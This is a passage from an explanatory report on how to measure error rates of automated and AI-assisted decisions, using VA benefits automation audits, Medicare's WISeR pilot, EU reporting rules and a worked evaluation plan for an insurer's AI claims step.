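Headlines can also change the unit being counted. WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) concerns another VA system, which automatically generates decisions on some survivors' claims. The 98 per cent refers to award letters that left out required findings or failed to summarise the evidence properly. A family could receive such a letter and still be paid correctly. Nieberg's *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims* (2026) reports that the inspector general also found at least $2.7 million in wrongly approved payments but no examples of wrong denials.

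### What the rise in errors shows

VA's press secretary attributed the rise in evidence-gathering errors to more veterans asking for a higher-level review, in which a senior employee reconsiders a decision. The Beam replied that the share of decisions sent back had also grown, from about 23 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 35 per cent in 2026.

More reviews and a larger share sent back both seem to have contributed. *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026), by a former VA appeals judge whose law firm represents veterans, gives VA's figures for higher-level reviews, which rose from 115,835 in fiscal 2021 to 283,975 in 2025. The number of errors grew about fivefold between 2021 and 2026. The share sent back rose from 23 to 35 per cent, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5. To account for the rest, the number of reviews would have to have grown 3.3-fold, to about 380,000 in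 2026, a third more than in 2025. Reviews had grown by 30 per cent the year before, so the two changes could plausibly explain the whole rise.

Reviewers are sending back a larger share, possibly because VA is making more mistakes or because veterans have become better at choosing which decisions to contest. The claims also changed after August 2022, when a new law, the PACT Act, brought in millions of claims about toxic exposure.

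The reviewers may have changed as well. The share of higher-level reviews that ended in a grant rose every year, from 14.5 per cent in fiscal 2019 to 24.2 per cent in 2025, and the rise began before VA introduced the tool. Hennings thinks the rise is consistent with reviewers becoming more willing to disagree with the original decision. A grant differs from an order to collect more evidence, but if reviewers have become more willing to issue both, some of the extra errors come from a change in the oracle.

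Like the insurer's successful appeals, the count gives at best a minimum number of errors.

### How good VA's own reviewers are

A random sample gives the accuracy rate a better basis, but the rate still depends on VA's quality reviewers. The inspector general's 2020 report found that a senior reviewer reread a claim only if the first reviewer had found an error affecting benefits, and then checked only the errors already identified. As with SNAP's error review committees, this favours a lower error count. The inspector general re-examined 100 claims and estimated that about 55 per cent of all claims had deficiencies. That figure can't be compared with the accuracy rate because it includes procedural faults that didn't affect benefits.

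An earlier audit checked VA's reported accuracy of 87 per cent for compensation decisions in the year to February 2008. After re-examining claims, the inspector general put the figure at about 77 per cent, or 679,000 of almost 882,000, according to testimony by The American Legion (2010), a veterans' organisation. This meets the requirement in the fourth row of the table, because a better oracle measured the mistakes of the usual one and someone then corrected the published figure.

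GAO's *Veterans' Disability Benefits* (2014) found that VA measured accuracy by sampling about the same number of claims from each regional office, whatever its size, and did not weight the results. Correcting this lowered the national accuracy estimate for fiscal 2013 only from 89.5 to 89.1 per cent, but it moved the Los Angeles office from 46th place to 56th out of 57. The sample also underrepresented claims transferred between offices, which had historically been less accurate.

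VA accepted all of GAO's recommendations and most of the inspector general's from 2020, so the present system may be better. But without a recent independent recheck of a random sample, an auditor should describe the 94 per cent figure as agreement with VA's quality reviewers.

### Sixty claims from the start of the project

The closest look at automated claims covers the project's first ten months, when the tool handled only requests to increase compensation for high blood pressure. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) reviewed random samples of 30 of the 97 claims completed from December 2021 to May 2022 and 30 of the 86 completed from June to September. Staff had decided 16 of the 60 wrongly, 8 in each sample.

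The estimated error rate is 27 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 17 to 36 per cent after allowing for the small number of claims in the project. That means roughly 32 to 66 wrong decisions among all 183 claims. VA's ordinary quality reviews had covered only 3 of the 183 and found no errors. If 27 per cent of the decisions were wrong, a random sample of three would contain no errors about 39 per cent of the time.

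The inspector general also examined the tool's summaries and found 28 of the 60 deficient. Some left out blood pressure readings, and one listed oxygen levels as blood pressure. VA's own reviewers had checked summaries for 167 of the 183 claims and reported 100 per cent accuracy. A contractor later reviewed 37 summaries and found errors in every one. VA explained that its reviewers had noticed deficiencies but that it counted only those caused by faulty programming logic. The 100 per cent figure therefore reflected only errors in the program's logic, but the staff who used the summaries needed to know whether any readings were missing.

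Even the count of 16 wrong decisions depends on how many blood pressure readings are considered enough to decide a claim. The project's leaders had told staff that one could be enough, while VA's manual called for three in an examination. VA's lawyers saw little legal risk in using one reading, but an internal medical opinion was that one was not enough. VA agreed with the inspector general's findings and settled on three.

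### Whether automation caused the errors

The inspector general blamed the wrong decisions mainly on this guidance. Staff said they would have decided the same claims differently outside the project. So the project probably caused errors, but mostly through its instructions to people. The software seems to have contributed in at least one case. An employee apparently relied on the two readings in the summary, missed a third in the medical records, and granted an increase that the evidence did not support.

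The review had no comparison group of claims processed by hand, so it can't show how much the tool raised the error rate. It also covered only one condition and an early version of the tool, which VA has since changed.

The national figures can't settle the question either, because VA doesn't count automated and human mistakes separately. In April 2026 the tool was handling up to 50,000 claims a month, about a fifth of the disability claims VA was completing. If it was also involved in a fifth of the decisions that veterans contested, and reviewers still sent back 23 per cent of the others, they would have had to send back 83 per cent of those involving the tool to raise the overall share to 35 per cent. This rough calculation suggests that the tool is not the whole explanation. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* points to another possible cause,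 the pressure to decide claims faster.

None of this shows that the tool is harmless. VA employees at several offices told The American Legion in 2025 that it often missed details, and in one 2025 case an appeals judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's records. These cases show that the tool makes mistakes that can reach a decision, but not how often. Devlin's claim that AI tools raised accuracy has the same weakness as the claim that they raised errors, because both infer cause from two things changing over the same years.

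VA could test whether the tool's summary leads staff to make more errors by randomly assigning eligible claims to be handled with or without it. Outside reviewers would then judge both groups without knowing which claims had the summary. About 1,200 single-condition claims in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 6 to 9 per cent. VA handles 50,000 claims a month, enough for such a test in a few days.

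### Why an approval rate is not an error rate

In January 2026 the US government began WISeR, a six-year pilot in six states in which technology companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. The agency in charge says licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the agency in March for records about the pilot. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the group alleges that approval rates in Texas are far below the roughly 92 per cent in Medicare Advantage. It also objects that the companies can earn up to 20 per cent of the savings from denied care.

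A low approval rate would be a reason to investigate, but it would not show that the denials are wrong. The pilot covers treatments that the agency considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, so a smaller share of requests may deserve approval. If 60 of 100 requests meet Medicare's rules, a reviewer who approves 60 might make no mistakes, but one who approves 92 of the 100 makes at least 32.

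The reviewer who approves 60 of the 100 requests might also make 80 mistakes, by approving all 40 invalid requests and denying 40 valid ones. In general, if a share A of requests is approved and a share v is valid, the share of wrong decisions can range from the difference between A and v up to the smaller of A + v and 2 − A − v. So an auditor can learn little about errors from an approval rate even when v is known, and nobody has published v for WISeR's requests.

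The lawsuit seeks records and does not challenge the pilot. Estimating the error rate would still require clinicians with no share in the savings to review random samples of approvals and denials.

### What EU law requires providers to report

Two European laws require some companies to publish accuracy figures. Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, including those that help public authorities decide who receives essential benefits. A European counterpart of VA's tool could therefore fall under it, but the travel insurer's AI step probably would not, because the Act's insurance category covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

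Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Providers will have to state that level, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. The article doesn't define what counts as a correct answer or who should determine it. For measurement methods, it relies on benchmarks that the European Commission is to encourage. Article 10 comes closer to specifying an oracle, since it requires test data to be as free of errors and as complete as possible for the system's purpose. But a provider could still use an agency's past decisions, including its mistakes, as reference labels.

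Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires online services, apart from most small ones, to report at least once a year on any automated content moderation they use, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". It doesn't specify an oracle, so one platform could count only the removals it reversed after complaints, while another could have moderators re-read a random sample. Readers can compare these figures only if each platform also explains who decided that a removal was wrong and how the cases reached them.

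## A complete plan, worked through

The travel insurer wants a new version of its AI step to approve and deny claims of up to 1,000 euros without a handler reading them first. In April it writes an evaluation plan for a trial in May. During the trial, the new version will decide all 10,000 claims, but handlers will still determine what each traveller receives. The insurer expects about 8,000 approvals, 1,000 denials and 1,000 referrals.

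### The plan, field by field

| Field | What the insurer writes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | This version's choice to approve, deny or refer one claim, with separate results for each action | A wrong denial costs the traveller money, and a wrong approval costs the insurer money |
| Definition of correctness | A denial is correct if the policy excludes the claim or, where its wording is open, if a competent handler could defend the denial. Only the file at the time counts, plus documents the AI step had a duty to request | Later luck doesn't count against the AI step, but its own omissions do |
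| Main oracle | Two handlers label each file separately. A third settles disagreements and re-reads as many agreed files | Many denials depend on judgement, and re-reading only disagreements would miss shared mistakes |
| Fallback | If the file doesn't settle a fact that the AI step should have checked, an investigator asks the airline or hospital within 14 days | One telephone call may settle a case that no amount of re-reading can |
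| Independence | Internal audit draws the sample and stores the first labels. Reviewers list the acceptable actions without seeing the AI step's decision, and engineers don't see the sampled files | The people who gain from a good score can't influence it |
| Oracle tests | Internal audit hides 40 old claims with known answers among the files: 20 that deserved a denial and 20 that didn't. The panel must get at least 18 of each 20 right | A careless panel would make the AI step look better or worse than it is |
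| Sample | 400 denials, 200 approvals and 100 referrals, drawn at random from May's decisions | Denials are rare and do the most harm when wrong |
| Analysis | The share of wrong decisions in each group, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval for future claims of the same kind | The board is deciding about future claims |
| Thresholds | The upper limit of the interval must be below 5 per cent for denials, and also for approvals | At 5 per cent, wrong denials cost as much as having handlers read every denial |
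| Undecidable cases | They count as wrong when the insurer tests whether a limit is met, and the report gives their number | Otherwise the panel could help the AI step pass by calling hard cases undecidable |
| If the denials miss the limit | The AI step may still deny claims for losses outside the dates of cover, if those denials meet the limit. The insurer may also review 400 more denials, once | Nobody can search the results for a lucky group or keep sampling until the AI step passes |
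| Stopping the launch | The head of internal audit can stop it at any stage. Only the board can restart it | The manager who wants the launch shouldn't decide whether it is safe |

The 5 per cent limit for denials comes from the insurer's costs. Suppose denied claims average 200 euros and each wrong denial leads to another 200 euros in costs, for a total of 400. If having a handler read a denial costs 20 euros, reading every denial pays for itself when more than 20 / 400, or 5 per cent, are wrong. The same reasoning would allow 10 per cent for approvals, because a wrong payment costs only 200 euros. The board chooses 5 per cent anyway, since dishonest claimants may learn which claims get through.

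The limit applies to the error rate based on the panel's labels, which can be wrong. If the panel misses one in ten wrong denials, a measured error rate of 5 per cent could mean a true rate of about 5.6 per cent. The board should accept that difference in advance or set a lower limit. The 40 old claims can expose a bad panel, but they are too few to measure a good panel's error rates precisely.

The whole review costs about 32,000 euros. Two readings of 740 files cost 29,600, and the third handler's work adds about 2,800 if the first two disagree on one file in ten. With six handlers sharing the readings, each needs roughly 80 hours.

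### Sampling denials more heavily

If the insurer drew 700 claims at random from all 10,000, only about 70 would be denials. If 2 of those were wrong, the interval for the error rate would run from about 1 to 10 per cent, which is too wide to test a 5 per cent limit. The insurer therefore reviews 40 per cent of the denials but only 2.5 per cent of the approvals. To estimate the total for May, it has to weight each group by the number of claims that one reviewed claim represents:

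| Decision | Claims in May | Reviewed | Claims each one represents | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | 1,000 | 400 | 2.5 | 12 | 30 |
| Approve | 8,000 | 200 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Refer | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 700 | | 24 | 210 |

The estimated error rate is 210 in 10,000, or 2.1 per cent. Without weights it would be 24 in 700, or 3.4 per cent, because the sample contains a far larger share of denials and referrals than a normal month's claims.

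Because the insurer sampled denials heavily, it is less certain about approvals. Of the 200 approvals checked, 2 were wrong, which gives an interval of 0.3 to 3.6 per cent, or about 20 to 290 wrong approvals a month. The top of that interval is below the 5 per cent limit, so the approvals pass.

The board shouldn't rely on the overall 2.1 per cent alone. Nearly half of the estimated errors are unnecessary referrals, which waste 20 euros of handler time each and do the traveller little harm.

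### Twelve wrong denials in 400

The panel finds that 12 of the 400 denials were wrong and none were undecidable. This 3 per cent error rate doesn't meet the insurer's rule, even though it is below 5 per cent.

The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, contains every true error rate that is reasonably compatible with the sample. For an observed share p among n cases, it includes each rate w for which

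|p − w| ≤ 1.96 × √(w(1 − w) / n).

If the true rate were 5 per cent, the right-hand side would be 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or 2.1 percentage points. The observed 3 per cent is only 2 points below 5, so the insurer can't rule out 5 per cent. The full interval runs from 1.7 to 5.2 per cent.

With 11 wrong denials, the upper limit would have been 4.9 per cent. The insurer can therefore state its rule as a count before May: the denials pass if at most 11 of the 400 are wrong or undecidable. It can also work out how often an AI step would pass:

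| True share of wrong denials | Chance of passing with 400 reviews |
|---|---|
| 2% | 89% |
| 3% | 46% |
| 5% | 2% |

A sample of 400 is good at stopping AI steps that are wrong 5 per cent of the time, but it also stops more than half of those that are wrong 3 per cent. If the insurer expects an error rate near 3 per cent, it should plan a larger sample from the start. With 800 reviews, a step with a 3 per cent error rate would have about a 77 per cent chance of passing.

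### Why the insurer fixes the rules first

A manager who wants to launch could find several respectable reasons to pass the same 12 denials:

| Calculation | Upper limit | Below 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| The planned Wilson interval | 5.2% | No |
| The ordinary textbook interval | 4.7% | Yes |
| A Wilson limit with 95 per cent confidence on the upper side only | 4.7% | Yes |
| The Wilson interval for May's 1,000 denials alone, ignoring future ones | 4.6% | Yes |
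| The planned interval, after a reviewer changes one label to "correct" | 4.9% | Yes |

The textbook interval is the weakest of these because it is unreliable when errors are rare, but a competent statistician could defend the one-sided limit. The calculation in the fourth row is correct for May, but the board wants to know about June. If the insurer chose its calculation after seeing the 12 errors, the board couldn't tell whether the manager had picked it because it let the AI step pass.

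Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval* (2026), propose that AI evaluators pre-register their plans, as many researchers in medicine and psychology already do. Before collecting data, the evaluators record their purpose, methods, planned analysis and success criteria, including how much uncertainty they will accept. They store this record in a time-stamped repository, which can be private. Carro and colleagues warn that companies otherwise have a strong incentive to report the metrics and comparisons that make their systems look good. They argue mainly from experience in other fields, where pre-registration tends to reduce false positives.

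They allow evaluators to depart from the plan if they explain why. For the insurer, this works for practical changes. Internal audit can replace a reviewer who falls ill, or give the airline another week to answer. Each log entry should record the date, the reason and which results the person proposing the change had already seen.

The insurer should be stricter about the definition of correctness, the limit and the calculation. Readers of a research paper can discount a late change, but here a late change could put the AI step into use. If the insurer changes any of the three after someone has seen the labels, it should apply the new rule only to a new sample. It can still report unplanned findings if it says they were unplanned. For example, the engineers would want to know if 9 of the 12 wrong denials involved hospital stays.

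Carro and colleagues consider their protocol a poor fit for purely exploratory work, very short deadlines and routine evaluations with settled methods. The insurer's monthly checks after launch are routine evaluations of this kind, so one standing plan is enough for them.

### More reviews or narrower use

Under the plan, one of the insurer's two options after the 12 errors is to review 400 more denials from June and apply the same rule to all 800. The combined sample would pass with at most 27 wrong denials. If the true error rate is 3 per cent, the chance of passing is about 85 per cent. The reviews would cost about 17,600 euros.

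The other option is to let the AI step deny only claims for losses outside the dates of cover. These make up 300 of the 1,000 monthly denials, and internal audit made sure that the sample of 400 included 120 of them. If the panel found none of the 120 wrong, the upper limit would be 3.1 per cent, so the AI step could deny these claims on its own while handlers read the other 700.

This saves up to 6,000 euros a month in handler time. Extending the AI step's authority to the other 700 denials would save another 14,000, but all 12 errors were in that group, a rate of 12 in 280, or 4.3 per cent. At that rate, about 30 wrong denials a month would cost 12,000 euros, leaving a net gain of only 2,000. The extra reviews would take about nine months to pay for themselves, and the insurer may well have updated the AI step by then, so narrower use is the better choice.

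An insurer with ten times as many claims would probably decide differently, because it would gain 20,000 euros a month from the wider use and still need the same number of reviews.

Each additional way to pass also makes a bad AI step more likely to pass. If 5 per cent of every kind of denial were wrong, the chance of passing by at least one of the three routes (the first 400, the 120 or the 800) would be no more than about 5 per cent. The board can accept that because it knows the number of routes. If the insurer instead searched ten groups of 40 denials for a group without errors, it would find one about three times in four at the same error rate.

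### The sentence for each result

The insurer writes the report's conclusions in April too, so that nobody can soften them in June.

| Result | What the report may say | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| At most 11 of the 400 denials are wrong or undecidable | "By the panel's labels, the sample supports an error rate below 5 per cent for this version's denials, on claims like those in May." | Limited use for all denials |
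| At least 12 are wrong or undecidable, but fewer than 29 are wrong | "The sample doesn't show whether the error rate is below 5 per cent." | Narrower use or one further sample |
| At least 29 are wrong | "By the panel's labels, more than 5 per cent of this version's denials are wrong." | The AI step goes back to the engineers |
| At most 1 of the 120 denials based on dates is wrong or undecidable | "The sample supports an error rate below 5 per cent for denials based on the dates of cover. It doesn't support this for other denials." | Limited use for these denials, if the 400 gave no clear answer |
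| The panel fails its known-answer test | "We can't say how often the denials were wrong." | Internal audit appoints a new panel |

Undecidable cases count as wrong in the first row but not in the third. The insurer therefore needs evidence from the decidable cases to conclude that the AI step meets the limit or that it doesn't. Twelve errors put the result in the second row.

### Relying on the AI step in stages

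In the May trial, the AI step can't harm a traveller, because nobody acts on its decisions. The trial can still expose a weak system, as did the pilots that Lebovitz and colleagues observed. It isn't perfectly realistic, though. If the AI step's output is a request for a baggage receipt, nobody sends the request. The insurer can supply the receipt if a handler obtained it for the same claim, but otherwise the reviewers can judge only whether requesting it was the right decision.

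Limited use starts in July. The AI step denies claims outside the dates of cover, and each month a handler reviews a random 50 of these 300 denials before the letters go out. A program also compares the dates for all 300 with the original documents. If the handler finds no mistakes in three months, or 150 reviews, the rule of three puts the error rate for these denials below 2 per cent.

Before the AI step is used more widely, a new sample of the other denials must meet the 5 per cent limit, because good results on dates are little evidence that it can decide whether someone left a bag unattended. Once the board allows wider use, the handler reviews a random 50 of all 1,000 denials each month, and internal audit investigates if 5 or more are wrong. If the error rate stays at 3 per cent, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 2 per cent of months. If the rate rises to 10 per cent,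 the review will trigger one in 57 per cent of months, so the insurer has about an 81 per cent chance of noticing within two months.

Richard and colleagues likewise recommend staged fielding for agentic systems, because testers can collect some evidence only when a system is in use. They say the responsible authority has to keep renewing the decision to field such a system as the evidence ages.

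### What triggers a new check

Some changes affect the AI step and others affect the oracle, so the insurer seldom has to repeat everything.

| Change | What the insurer can keep | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, new instructions or new tools for the AI step | The panel's lists of acceptable actions for old files, for a quick comparison | A new sample before launch, and the error rates of any model judge it uses |
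| New policy wording | Labels that depend only on unchanged clauses | The definition, the known answers and the affected labels |
| A different mix of claims, as in the skiing season | Error rates for each type of claim, if it has enough labels | The weights, and more reviews of types that were rare before |
| New reviewers, a new training manual or a new model judge | Labels from the old reviewers | The known-answer test, and a second reading of some old files |
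| A new document scanner or a new format for airline records | The definition and the old labels | A check that reviewers and programs still receive the right facts |
| Five or more wrong denials in a monthly review | Nothing, until internal audit knows the cause | The review, while handlers take over the affected denials |

The insurer also needs a way to notice changes. The evaluation library that Arora and colleagues built calculates a fingerprint, a short code derived from the model, the data and the settings. If the fingerprint changes, the insurer knows that something in the configuration has changed. But Arora and colleagues caution that identical fingerprints don't guarantee identical results.

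An AI step that keeps earlier claims in memory may also behave differently from one week to the next without any update. This is one reason for the expiry conditions Richard and colleagues recommend. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing describes evaluation results as generally time-bound, especially for AI systems. The insurer could let its approval lapse after 12 months even if nothing in the table has happened.

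### How the plan compares with current guidance

The US rules for federal agencies cover similar decisions, though they don't bind a private travel insurer. Memorandum M-25-21 from OMB, the White House budget office, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. This includes AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on someone's access to insurance or government services. Unless an official grants a waiver, an agency must test the AI before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. The agency must also monitor the AI in use and, where appropriate, offer people a human review and an appeal. If it doesn't comply, it must stop using the AI.

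These duties resemble the insurer's independence safeguards, stopping rule and monthly reviews. OMB also requires agencies to plan for reassessment after a "significant modification", meaning a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. But the minimum practices don't specify how an agency should establish the right answers, or require it to set an error limit before testing. The closest wording is that impact assessments should use "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes". An agency could meet that standard with a poor proxy, such as the medical costs used in the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

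OMB is also more lenient towards pilots. It exempts those of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. The insurer's plan instead requires the most intensive checking during limited use, when the insurer knows least about how the AI step behaves with real customers.

NIST's guidance is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST, 2026) announces draft practices for defining objectives, running automated benchmarks and reporting the results. Such benchmarks come with an answer key or a scoring program, so the draft suits the insurer's practice claims better than its live denials. NIST says these evaluations can't meet every objective. A separate NIST publication demonstrates, on 22 language models,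 a statistical method that in many cases measures the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely. An insurer could use it to get a better interval around a score, but mistakes in the answer key would still shift the score.

The 2025 outline distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether it suits its intended use. The insurer verifies its AI step by comparing denials with the policy, and validates it by asking whether the error rate is low enough to let the AI step deny claims alone. NIST also wants samples from which evaluators can generalise, and the insurer's random sample meets that requirement. But the outline's example of a test, which scores how often a system gives "canonical responses" to a dataset, assumes that the right responses are already known.

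In August 2026, NIST proposed a more flexible approach in its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations. Marks (2026), a risk adviser, explains in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that an organisation begins with its objectives, then decides what to measure, takes the measurements and interprets them. The framework has no standard list of tests that every system must pass, so the insurer would still have to choose its own oracle. Marks wants managers to ask what an evaluation left untested before they rely on a pass. For the insurer's narrower use, the untested cases include every denial that depends on something other than dates.

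Medical research has the most detailed requirements for reference answers. STARD is a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare a test's results with a "reference standard", the medical term for an oracle. Under the 2015 version, published by the EQUATOR Network, researchers must describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, explain why they chose it, and report whether the people applying it knew the new test's results and how unclear results were handled. These items closely match the insurer's fields for the main oracle, independence and undecidable cases.

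*The STARD-AI reporting guideline* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the checklist for AI. STARD-AI has 40 items, of which 14 are new and four are revised, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows it. The AUDIT-AI researchers filled in the checklist before they had results and left the results items for later. The insurer could use STARD-AI the same way in April to look for gaps in its plan.

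Requiring such a checklist may improve what researchers report. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compared 39 articles published in the journal *Radiology* in 2015 with 27 published in 2019, after the journal made STARD compulsory. The share that explained whether patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience sample rose from 56 to 93 per cent, and the share that stated objectives and hypotheses rose from 31 to 59 per cent. The samples are small, and other things may have changed in those four years. STARD is also a reporting standard, so researchers can comply by honestly describing a weak reference standard. An insurer that used successful appeals as its only oracle could fill in every item without its board knowing how many of the other denials were wrong.
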